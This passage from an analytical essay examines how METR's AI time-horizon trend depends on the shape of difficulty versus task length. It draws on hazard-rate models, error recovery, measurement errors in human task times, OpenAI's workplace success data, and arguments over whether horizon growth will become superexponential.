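In this model, the half-life determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, all these horizons double every seven months. Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times at 50% and 80%. The 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50%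 horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag would be under two years.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six AI agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter per agent instead of two. He did not run a statistical test, and he described the results as suggestive.

People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the curve combined people of different skill, and such a mixture declines more slowly than any single exponential. In a footnote he added that differences between tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI.

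### Does the hazard fall during a task?

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's model:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the timescale, and the shape parameter κ determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this as evidence against his own hypothesis. He wrote that the models' values cluster around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

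The table compares three test-takers that all have a one-hour horizon but differ in κ.

| κ | Success on 6-minute tasks | Success on 10-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 0.1% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 (typical AI model) | 84% | 6% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 20% | 0.04 seconds |

For a given horizon, a lower κ means a higher chance of success on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower chance on shorter ones. Estimates at the extremes depend heavily on which curve is fitted. Ord reports that METR's logistic curve fits only slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer.

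METR's slopes are consistent with Hamilton's fits. With a constant hazard, success near the 50% mark would fall by 0.96 logits for each doubling of task length, but METR's horizons at 50% and 80% imply a slope of only 0.5 to 0.7. Multiplying 0.96 by a κ of 0.6 gives 0.58, which is within that range.

A Weibull curve with a fixed κ leaves D straight, so a falling hazard does not by itself make horizons grow superexponentially. On the scale used above, ln(−ln p) = κ ln(t) − κ ln(s), so each doubling of task length still adds a fixed amount of difficulty, though a smaller amount than under a constant hazard. Halving the hazard at every point multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/κ), or about 3.2 when κ is 0.6. The horizon therefore grows faster for a given rate of improvement, but its doubling time stays constant. The doubling time would shorten if κ fell from one generation of models to the next.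 Ord saw little change in κ as models improved and found that the progress came through s.

### Differences between tasks

In November 2026 Zhao showed that the Weibull fits can't establish that the hazard falls during a task. METR's curves compare tasks of different lengths, and a hazard that is constant within each task but varies between tasks can produce the same curve.

Suppose an AI has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would then succeed on 20% of two-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 36%, because almost all of its successes at one hour come from the easier tasks, and it still does well on those at two hours. An analyst who saw only the averages would infer a falling hazard, although the hazard on each task is constant.

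Zhao proved that this ambiguity is general. A fitted Weibull shape of κ shows only that the shape within tasks is at least κ, so a fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises. The proof assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. In one simulation with a constant hazard within each task, the fitted κ was 0.53.

Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information. If tasks differ greatly, two attempts at one task will usually have the same result. In Zhao's model, the chance that two attempts both succeed on tasks of length t equals the chance that one attempt succeeds on tasks of length 2^(1/κ) × t, where κ is now the shape within tasks. Applying this to METR's records, Zhao found no AI model whose hazard clearly fell in any of the main analyses. For all five frontier models in METR's earlier data and nine of ten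 in the later data, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. But when he restricted the later data to tasks that people had timed, none of the ten had a clearly rising hazard.

Even this result assumes that the opening steps are as easy in a long task as in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused the largest part of the drop in both models. An apparently rising hazard could therefore mean that long tasks are harder from the start. These experiments with two small models on one artificial task show that the assumption can fail,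 but they don't measure how badly it fails on METR's tasks.

The dispute affects how fast horizons grow more than whether they grow exponentially. If every task's hazard halves, the 50% horizon grows by a factor of 3.2 when the shape within tasks is 0.6, by 2 when it is 1 and by 1.4 when it is 2. In each case, hazards that fall exponentially over time make the horizon grow exponentially.

Experiments that score every step avoid some of these problems. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The best model that answered without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step, but its success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers, its later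 answers became less accurate, and larger models were no less affected. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. The rising hazard in these experiments therefore seems to come from how models are trained and used, and it doesn't have to persist.

### Recovering from errors

In the step model, any error fails the whole task, but an agent can notice a failed test and fix its code. If general agency skills make long tasks easier, the most concrete way they do so is by helping the agent recover from errors.

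Let e be the chance of an error per step and u the share of errors that the AI fails to repair. The chance of a fatal error per step is e × u, and for small values the horizon is about

0.693 / (e × u)

If an AI makes an error on 4% of steps and fails to repair half of those errors, its fatal error rate is 2% and its horizon is about 35 steps. Halving both the error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired reduces the fatal error rate to 0.5% and raises the horizon to about 139 steps, which is two doublings.

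If the error rate e halves every a months and the unrepaired share u halves every b months, the horizon doubles 1/a + 1/b times a month. If only the error rate is falling, and it halves every seven months, the horizon's doubling time is also seven months. If the unrepaired share then starts to halve every seven months too, the doubling time drops to 3.5 months and stays there. This resembles the acceleration in METR's data, but the arithmetic doesn't show that better recovery caused it.

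Recovery can produce a singularity if the share of errors that the AI repairs rises linearly. Suppose the AI keeps making errors at 4% of steps, but the share it repairs rises from 50% by ten percentage points a year. The horizon goes from 35 steps to 43, 58, 87 and 173, and becomes infinite after five years. As with a linear trend in q, this happens only because the trend brings unrepaired errors to zero at a finite date.

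Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated. A contaminated run can fail for good, with probability b, which they set at 5%, or return to clean, with probability r. The share of errors that end in failure is b / (b + r). Raising r from zero to 25% cuts this share from 100% to 17% and raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. It also lengthens the 50% horizon from about 44 steps to 153.

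Better recovery has a limit in this model. If a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing at the next step, it can't have more than a 95% chance of being repaired there, so at least one error in 20 is fatal. To get past that limit, the AI has to make fewer errors or make them easier to reverse, for example by saving its work. Restoring saved work doesn't undo a sent message or payment, though. Wang and colleagues used an AI annotator to examine 95 failed runs of systems with several cooperating agents. They judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to recover in 35 of them. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These runs all failed, so they can't show how often agents recover, but they suggest there is room to improve.

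Measured recovery rates vary widely. According to *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later repaired only 19% of its erroneous steps on two tests of tool use. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that stronger agents recovered from a substantial share of their errors unaided, typically within two steps. On the tasks they shared, the rate of unaided recovery was 21 percentage points higher for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for its older Claude 3.7. That is consistent with u falling over time, but two models are too few to show whether it falls exponentially.

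The two rates may also be linked, because the errors that remain as models improve could be the hardest to notice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 27% of its errors without help. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 17% of its errors. After these fixes, about 25% of GPT-3.5's answers were still wrong, compared with about 5% of the strongest model's. The error rate therefore fell by a factor of 5.0, but it would have fallen by a factor of 5.7 if both models had fixed the same share of their errors.

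Recovery bends D only if the share of errors left unrepaired depends on task length. If that share falls by the same factor with each doubling of length, D is less steep but still straight. D flattens only if that factor grows with length. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), the unrepaired share instead rose with workload size. Five models recovered from 84% of failed subgoals within three further checks on workloads of size 64K, but from only 70% on workloads about 16 times larger, so the unrepaired share roughly doubled over four doublings of the workload.

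### What an infinite horizon would require

METR (2026) considers the argument for an eventual infinite horizon a good one, but such a horizon requires hazard to meet a strict condition. The chance of completing a task is e^(−H), where H is the total hazard from beginning to end. The success rate stays above 50% on tasks of every length only if H stays below ln(2), or about 0.693, even over an endless task.

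*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that an infinite time horizon is impossible as long as unrecoverable errors have any chance of occurring, because one will eventually occur. That is correct if the chance per hour never falls below some fixed positive level, but not if it shrinks quickly enough. Suppose the first hour of a task carries a total hazard of 0.1, the second hour adds 0.05, and each further doubling of length adds 10% less than the previous doubling. The total hazard approaches 0.6, so the success rate never falls below about 55%. The essay also considers lenient grading. If a video game passes when 80% of its levels work, an error in one level doesn't fail the task.

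Small differences in hazard can determine whether the horizon is finite. If the second hour adds 0.07 instead of 0.05, with the same 10% reductions afterwards, the total approaches 0.8 and the horizon is finite, at more than a century of full-time work.

No Weibull curve with a positive κ meets the condition, because (t/s)^κ grows without limit. A falling hazard is therefore not enough for an infinite horizon. With a constant hazard, each doubling of task length adds twice as much hazard as the one before. With a κ of 0.6, each doubling adds 52% more than the one before, and even with Hamilton's estimate of 0.37 for people, it adds 29% more. An infinite horizon requires these additions to shrink towards zero, so κ would have to keep falling as tasks got longer. METR's tasks are too short to rule this out.

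## Measuring how difficulty rises with task length

The step models give reasons to expect a straight difficulty–duration curve, but only test results can show its actual shape. The basic measurement compares one AI's success on tasks of different lengths. If an AI completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of four-hour tasks, its log-odds of success fall from 1.4 to 0.4. The four-hour tasks are therefore about one logit harder on average, or half a logit per doubling of length. A task's difficulty is hard to estimate from an AI that always passes or always fails it, so weak AIs are most informative about short tasks and strong AIs about long ones. Measuring D over a wide range of lengths therefore requires placing many AIs on one scale.

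### One curve for all AIs

Nguyen and Fithian published a detailed estimate in October 2026, using METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks from 79 families of related tasks. They describe a general method that first estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of successes and failures. It then plots the difficulties against the logarithm of human time and fits a curve. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which the difficulty on the curve equals the AI's ability.

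Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a shared spline, a smooth curve built from polynomial pieces. The curve could take almost any shape as long as longer tasks never became easier on average. Their simpler model changed nothing else. A fuller model also gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around the curve. Tasks from the same family could be harder or easier together, and the amount of scatter could change with task length. Repeated attempts by one AI at the same task usually had the same result, so they counted for less than independent attempts would.

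A flexible curve will always fit the data it was fitted to at least as well as a straight line, so the researchers tested both models on tasks left out of the fit. They split the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four of the groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Splitting by family kept closely related tasks from appearing in both the fitted and the held-out groups. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models predicted better than the straight line on all 12.

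Much of the improvement came from AIs of about GPT-4's generation, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the two new models are nearly the same, and for most individual AIs the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. METR had tried splines earlier, but they fit no better than the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each AI, which leaves little data for each curve.

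The estimated curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the fitted model, an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better at tasks of any length than one with a four-minute horizon.

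Length predicts difficulty well across the whole range of METR's tasks but poorly within the flat stretch, so equal distances on the horizon plot do not represent equal gains in ability. The flat stretch may be specific to METR's tasks, because only some of the 79 task families have tasks of that length.

### Why METR's horizons track ability

Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled abilities match METR's horizons so closely because each AI's estimated ability depends on its results on every task. The tasks span about 17 doublings in length, and the flat stretch covers only four. A straight line is nearly right for the rest, so METR's fit ranks and spaces the AIs about correctly. The error enters only when the fit converts ability into a task length without accounting for the flat stretch. For some AIs with horizons in that stretch, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence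 intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian do not think the match was inevitable, and it would have failed if the curve had been less straight. They argue that if D is truly bent, METR's numbers measure ability and shouldn't be called time horizons, though they may still be valuable. If D's bend spans only a few doublings, the true horizon can speed up or slow down within that span while METR's plot stays nearly straight, so someone looking for acceleration could miss it.

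### Beyond a day

Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks on a straight-line fit will not detect a bend in D beyond the longest tasks. Their own cross-validation can't rule out such a bend either, because the tasks they held out were not longer than the ones they used for fitting.

Even the last part of the measured range depends on few tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that enlarging the task set to 228 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The range from eight to 30 hours covers about two doublings, so there are roughly 15 tasks per doubling. If each doubling adds 0.6 logits of difficulty, the spread among tasks of equal length is about 1.3 logits by Moss's estimate.

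The difference between the averages of two groups of 15 tasks then has a standard error of about 0.5 logits, even if researchers know every task's difficulty exactly. That is nearly as large as the 0.6 logits they are trying to measure, so they could hardly tell a straight D from one that had become half as steep. Reducing the error to 0.15 logits would take about 160 tasks in each group.

### Whether the spacing of tasks creates the exponential

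Some critics suspect that the exponential trend is built into the test. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reconstructed the trend from each model's overall accuracy, without looking at which tasks the model had passed. The author calculated the horizon that would produce the accuracy METR measured, given the distribution of task lengths and a logistic curve with its slope fixed at 0.7. These horizons also grew exponentially, and the author concluded that the trend followed almost tautologically from assuming a logistic curve.

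In the comments, a METR employee, speaking personally, replied that a crude straight-line fit to the success rates also gave exponential growth, so the logistic curve was not responsible. Another reader had estimated each model's success rate separately at each task length, without assuming any overall curve, and kept the lengths where the rate could not be distinguished from 50%. This gave a similar trend with more uncertainty. The METR employee thought the exponential growth came from three features of the data: task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a log scale, raw scores rise at a roughly linear rate, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks.

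To see how these features combine, suppose the tasks are spread evenly over 17 doublings in length, and each model passes every task shorter than its horizon and fails every longer one. Each doubling then contains about 6% of the tasks, so a gain of about six points in score doubles the horizon. One commenter gave overall scores of 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. In this simplified case, those five points would multiply the horizon by 1.8. METR's estimates for the two models differ by a factor of 2.1.

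The spacing explains why scores rise in a straight line when horizons grow exponentially, but it does not cause the exponential growth. If METR had instead spaced its tasks evenly between zero and 30 hours, models with horizons of one, two, four and eight hours would have scored about 3%, 7%, 13% and 27%. The scores would have accelerated, but the horizons would have been the same, because changing the mix of task lengths does not change the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. The spacing also does not determine when horizons grow. If progress had stopped in 2024, scores on the same tasks would have been flat from then on.

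In the same discussion, one commenter raised an objection that is harder to answer, worrying that "too much is being proven". If human times are spread across a log scale on many benchmarks, steady improvement on almost any of them would look like exponential growth in capability. The exponential might then come from how human time varies between tasks rather than from anything about AI. The commenter also doubted that a model with twice the horizon was twice as good at software engineering.

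Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, replied that the result would not appear on every benchmark. Many benchmarks cover too narrow a range of task lengths to show exponential growth, and on others length correlates poorly with difficulty for AI. But he agreed that the time a task takes humans probably rises exponentially with its intuitive complexity, because a task at one level combines several tasks from the level below. Getting groceries, for example, consists of driving to the store, shopping and driving back.

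Kwa also saw no reason why an agent with twice the horizon should feel twice as good. Its user has to intervene half as often, but each intervention takes longer because the agent has written more code and fails in more complicated ways. He would not be surprised if doubling the horizon made people only about 1.2 times faster on tasks much longer than the horizon.

Kwa's picture gives a reason to measure length in doublings, but it doesn't determine the shape of D. If each task consists of three tasks from the level below, human time triples at every level, which is 1.6 doublings. D is straight if every level also adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. That happens in the step model, where tripling the number of steps always has the same effect on the required reliability. D would steepen if higher levels required new skills, such as deciding how hundreds of parts should fit together.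 It would flatten if an AI could learn one way of combining parts and apply it at every level.

### Where length predicts poorly

Models can do much worse in one domain than another even if D has the same shape in both. In January 2026, Kwa wrote for METR that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. This gap is five to seven doublings. If it is the same at every task length, it delays progress in that domain but doesn't change the doubling time.

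A more serious problem arises when difficulty barely depends on length. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gave the example of a calculator. People take longer to multiply numbers by hand when the numbers have more digits, but a calculator gets every answer right until the result no longer fits. Its D is flat up to that size and then vertical, so extrapolating from its results on short problems would not reveal the limit.

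Task length has also predicted AI success poorly on several real sets of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that it found a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and that METR doubted whether the horizon was a sound measure there. They also cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which Mertens and colleagues collected thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on a broad range of labor-market tasks and found that human time predicted success poorly.

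OpenAI found that the price of a job did not correlate with success on SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of freelance software work. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why there was no correlation. This result is weaker evidence than the others because a job's price can be set without timing the work, and clients may pay more for urgency or scarce expertise.

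A low correlation does not always mean that D is flat. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the relationship between length and success on METR's tasks might depend on the shortest ones, which take less than a minute. When a reader repeated the calculation without them, length explained 51% of the variation in success, down from 83%. The slope hardly changed, with average success falling by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length, compared with 7.2 for the full set. One of METR's researchers explained that a narrower range of lengths always lowers the correlation. If every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the variation. For a domain with a narrow range of lengths, the slope is therefore a better guide to D than the correlation.

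If D is flat, a modest improvement in the AI can lengthen the horizon enormously. Suppose each doubling of task length adds 0.1 logits of difficulty in some domain, and ability rises by one logit a year. The horizon then doubles ten times in a year, growing about 1,000-fold. In that year, success rises from 50% to 73% on tasks at the original horizon, and from 27% to 50% on tasks 1,000 times longer. These gains are useful, but they look much larger when measured by the horizon than by success rates.

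### Errors in human times

Errors in the human times can also distort D. In METR's enlarged task set, 29% of the human times are expert estimates because timings were missing or unusable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long tasks have estimated times more often than short ones. She adds that there are far fewer very long tasks, and that the best models now pass nearly all the others. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

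An error that grows with task length matters most because it changes the slope of D. Suppose METR's estimates are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for tasks recorded as taking 16 hours. Those tasks really take eight hours, so the four recorded doublings from one hour to 16 are only three real doublings. If each real doubling adds 0.6 logits, the recorded slope is 0.45. Models that gain 1.8 logits a year would then appear to double their horizons every three months instead of every four. If the estimates for long tasks were too short, growth would appear slower than it was.

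*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how several such errors affect METR's results. It allowed for the small number of timings per task, the failed human attempts that METR excludes, and the rough estimates for tasks that no one completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

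The doubling time is robust partly because METR's tasks cover a wide range of lengths, which Kwa puts at roughly a factor of 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the longest human times are wrong by a factor of two, the average doubling time over the whole range changes by only about 8%. But if that error builds up over the last four doublings, the doubling time there changes by 25%, as in the example above. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with a similar warning that, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings, a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

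METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. This is one bias that ErnestScribbler identified but could not test for with the available data, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed. If the people who attempted the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted the one-hour tasks, the slower group would have needed 32 hours for the long tasks. The range from the short tasks to the long ones would then be five doublings rather than four, so D would be less steep than it looks, and a measured doubling time of four months would become 3.2 months.

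Random errors in recorded task times can also make D look flatter than it is at the longest lengths. Very long tasks are rare, so the tasks with the longest recorded times will include more overestimates than underestimates, and their true lengths tend to be shorter than recorded. If difficulty appears to level off at these lengths, a researcher would need reliable human timings of those tasks before concluding that it really does.

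The statistical fit is also most sensitive at that end. When METR corrected a mistake in the fit's regularization, which restrains extreme estimates, its estimated horizons for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

### From workplace success rates to doublings

Records of real work offer another way to estimate D. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often AI agents completed, without human intervention, the research tasks that staff gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results for two ranges of task length. The table adds the corresponding changes in logits.

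| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

On the shorter tasks, log-odds rose from −1.21 to −0.16, a gain of 1.05 logits in seven months. Dividing this gain by the slope converts it into doublings of the time horizon. A slope of 0.6 gives 1.75 doublings, or one every four months. A slope of 0.3 would give 3.5, and a slope of 1 would give just over one.

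The slope should come from the same tasks as the gain. OpenAI's figures are averages over tasks of very different difficulty, and averaging makes changes in log-odds smaller than they are on any single task. If the slope and the gain come from the same tasks, averaging shrinks both by about the same proportion, so their ratio is still roughly right. A slope from a test with more uniform tasks would be too steep, and dividing the gain by it would understate the number of doublings.

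Tasks in the second row of the table are about twice as long as those in the first, so the difference in log-odds between the rows is an estimate of that slope, the loss per doubling of task length. It was 0.69 logits in March and 0.46 in October. Dividing the 1.05-logit gain by the March slope gives 1.5 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. Using the October slope gives 2.3 doublings, or one every 3.1 months.

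Because the slope changed, the doubling time also depends on the success rate. The values in the table below come from a straight line through the two results for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the midpoint of its range on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 3.1 months |
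| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The first two rows are close to the data. Estimating the 50% horizon in March requires extending the line to tasks well under two hours, and estimating the 80% horizons requires extending it much further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) also concluded that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI was short and growing slowly. His central estimate was about 12 minutes, while his benchmark-based estimate for the frontier on September 1 was 26.7 hours.

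The 80% horizon is especially sensitive to tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to ability. If 15% of the delegated tasks are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks permission to use a system, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A small share of such tasks could keep the 80% horizon at a few minutes even if agents improved greatly on everything else.

Rounding can't explain the change in slope, because the unrounded slope must have been at least 0.62 in March and at most 0.50 in October. Agents may have improved more on the longer tasks, but researchers may also have changed what they delegated, as OpenAI warned. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised the success rates.

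Success in these data depends heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. This gap is 2.4 logits, equal to the effect of three and a half to five doublings of task length at the slopes above. If a workplace had only these two kinds of task, raising monitoring from 10% to 40% of the total would raise the average success rate from 30% to 47%, even if the agents did not improve.

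OpenAI's mix of work did change in this direction. An earlier report with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that use of agents to monitor runs had grown notably since January. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which could have lowered success rates. It's therefore unclear whether, because of changes in delegation, the 1.05-logit gain overstates or understates the change in ability.

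The definition of success also affects the slope. In the September report, an AI classifier judged the outcome of each task and estimated how long a person would have needed. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate for tasks of that length by more than half. If people step in more often on longer tasks, counting only unaided successes makes D steeper.

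Running October's agents on a fixed sample of March's tasks would remove the effect of changes in delegation. If OpenAI also had human timings for those tasks, it could estimate both the gain in ability and the slope of D from one set of results.

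## Weighing the claim that each doubling gets easier

METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so beliefs about D at a month or a year rest on argument. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, have made the main case that D flattens. They expect each doubling of the horizon to take less progress than the one before, even if AI does nothing to speed up AI research. Lifland measures progress by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. He thinks each doubling requires multiplying effective compute by a smaller factor than the last.

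To turn this into a claim about D, we need to know how ability depends on compute. Lifland expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. If ability in logits does the same, a doubling that needs a smaller multiple of compute must also add less difficulty, so D has to flatten as tasks get longer. The claim can be more or less ambitious:

- D flattens somewhere, so that some doublings add less difficulty than some earlier ones.
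- D flattens from today's horizons onward, so that every doubling beyond about a day adds less than the one before.
- D is bounded, so that all the remaining doublings together add only a finite number of logits.

D is flat between two and 30 minutes in Nguyen and Fithian's work, which is enough to make the weakest version of the claim true. That version implies little, though, because D steepens again after half an hour.

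Either of the other two versions can be true without the other. A square-root curve flattens at every length but has no ceiling. A curve that is straight up to ten years of work and then levels off does have a ceiling, but horizons would still grow exponentially until they reached ten years, so an argument for a ceiling doesn't show that growth is about to accelerate.

### Running out of new skills

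Kokotajlo argues that if an AI succeeds at tasks up to some length and fails at longer ones, it lacks some skill that matters only for the longer tasks. People have a finite number of skills that AIs lack, and he expects most of them to start mattering at fairly short lengths. Going from six minutes' work to an hour's takes many additional skills, while going from one day's work to ten days' takes few. He thinks tasks longer than a few years probably require no further skills. If AIs acquire the missing skills at a constant rate, the growth of their time horizons will accelerate.

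On this account, the slope of D at any length depends on how many skills first become necessary at that length. AI 2027's forecasters suggested that going from a week to a year might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week. In working time, the two gaps are nearly equal, at 5.6 and 5.3 doublings respectively. If D rises by 0.6 logits per doubling from an hour to a week, or 3.2 in total, it would rise by 1.6 from a week to a year, or just under 0.3 per doubling. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* goes further, suggesting that it takes more new skills to get from one second to one day than from one year to 100,000 years, though each gap is 16 to 17 doublings.

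The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist who published a critique of AI 2027's forecast, doubts that each doubling gets easier even for people. An amateur might get through a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job requires years of experience. titotal doubts the claim even more for language models, because they learn from enormous numbers of examples, and examples and tutorials are much scarcer for long tasks than for short ones.

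The point about experience matters because METR times people who already have the relevant expertise. David Rein told AXRP that METR wants to factor expertise out so that the measure comes closer to agency. The years someone spent becoming an expert therefore add nothing to a task's length, but they could add to its difficulty. How much they add for an AI depends on what the expert learned in those years. A language model should learn textbook knowledge easily, but a sense of which software design will still be manageable ten months later is harder to find in writing.

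The AI Futures Project gives some of the best evidence for titotal's side on the scarcity of examples. It says companies train AIs mostly on short tasks because these are quick to run and easy to grade. For a model to play a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours. The group thinks people can learn long tasks without so much practice partly because they learn from few examples, and partly because evolution selected their ancestors for long pursuits such as finding mates. Current AIs have neither advantage, which is a reason to expect D to be steep at long lengths.

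But companies could ease the scarcity by adding more long tasks to training, which would make those tasks easier for AI relative to short ones. D would then change from year to year, and horizons could accelerate even if D were a straight line at every date.

A more basic problem with the skills argument is that a task can be harder without requiring any new skill. In the step model, a task of 5,000 steps takes the same skill as one of 50, but the AI has to be more reliable at each step. When a commenter objected that AIs improve at skills gradually, Kokotajlo agreed that many skills come in degrees but thought this changed little. It seems to change a good deal, because if longer tasks only require the AI to use the same skills more reliably, running out of new skills leaves D straight. D flattens only if missing skills account for much of the difficulty.

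*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* makes a similar distinction using chess. A strong player can handle a position with many possible moves by ignoring most of them, but can still slip at any point in a long sequence of moves. The essay concludes that horizons should eventually grow superexponentially if lack of skill limits AI, and exponentially if random slips do. Superexponential growth could also end once slips become the main limit again. METR's data give Kokotajlo some support, since a model's repeated attempts at the same task have the same result more often than they would if slips were purely random.

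### Beating people at every length

The other main argument, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is that AI systems will eventually outperform humans at all task lengths, so the trend should eventually go to infinity. Kokotajlo finds it hard to picture the alternative, in which an AI does ten-year tasks almost perfectly but still fails at 160-year tasks until its time horizon has doubled four more times.

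Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, called this a good argument that horizons will eventually grow superexponentially, but added that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be. METR's researchers had made the argument in their original paper without basing a forecast on it. They thought a forecast would be too speculative because it would depend on prior beliefs about whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% faster than the last.

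The argument supports a ceiling on D but doesn't establish where D starts to bend toward it. Suppose the best model has a horizon of one working day, the next doubling adds 0.6 logits of difficulty, and D levels off 12 logits above its current value. If models gain 1.8 logits a year, the horizon becomes infinite after six years and eight months, whatever path D takes to the ceiling. The table compares two paths. In one, each doubling adds 5% less difficulty than the one before, starting now. In the other, the next 15 doublings each add 0.6 logits, and each later doubling adds a sixth less than the one before.

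| When D bends | Horizon after 3 years | Horizon after 5 years | Horizon after 6 years 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 13 years of work | 550,000 years of work | Infinite |
| After 15 doublings | 2 years of work | 131 years of work | Infinite |

In the second row, growth is exactly exponential for five years. Even someone who knew when the horizon would become infinite could not tell from that date which row is right.

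Lifland expects an earlier bend because he doubts there will be a sharp transition just before the end. If growth has to become superexponential by some point, he thinks it will probably do so noticeably earlier. That is reasonable, but the change could still come at horizons well beyond today's.

### Whether the horizon would really be infinite

The premise is also less secure than it looks, because an AI could beat people at every task length without reaching a 50% success rate at every length. People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, to a little over 20% on METR's 12-hour tasks. An AI that succeeded on 30% of those tasks would be better than people, but its 50% horizon would be shorter than 12 hours. AI 2027's forecasters originally declined to rely on the infinite-horizon argument for this reason.

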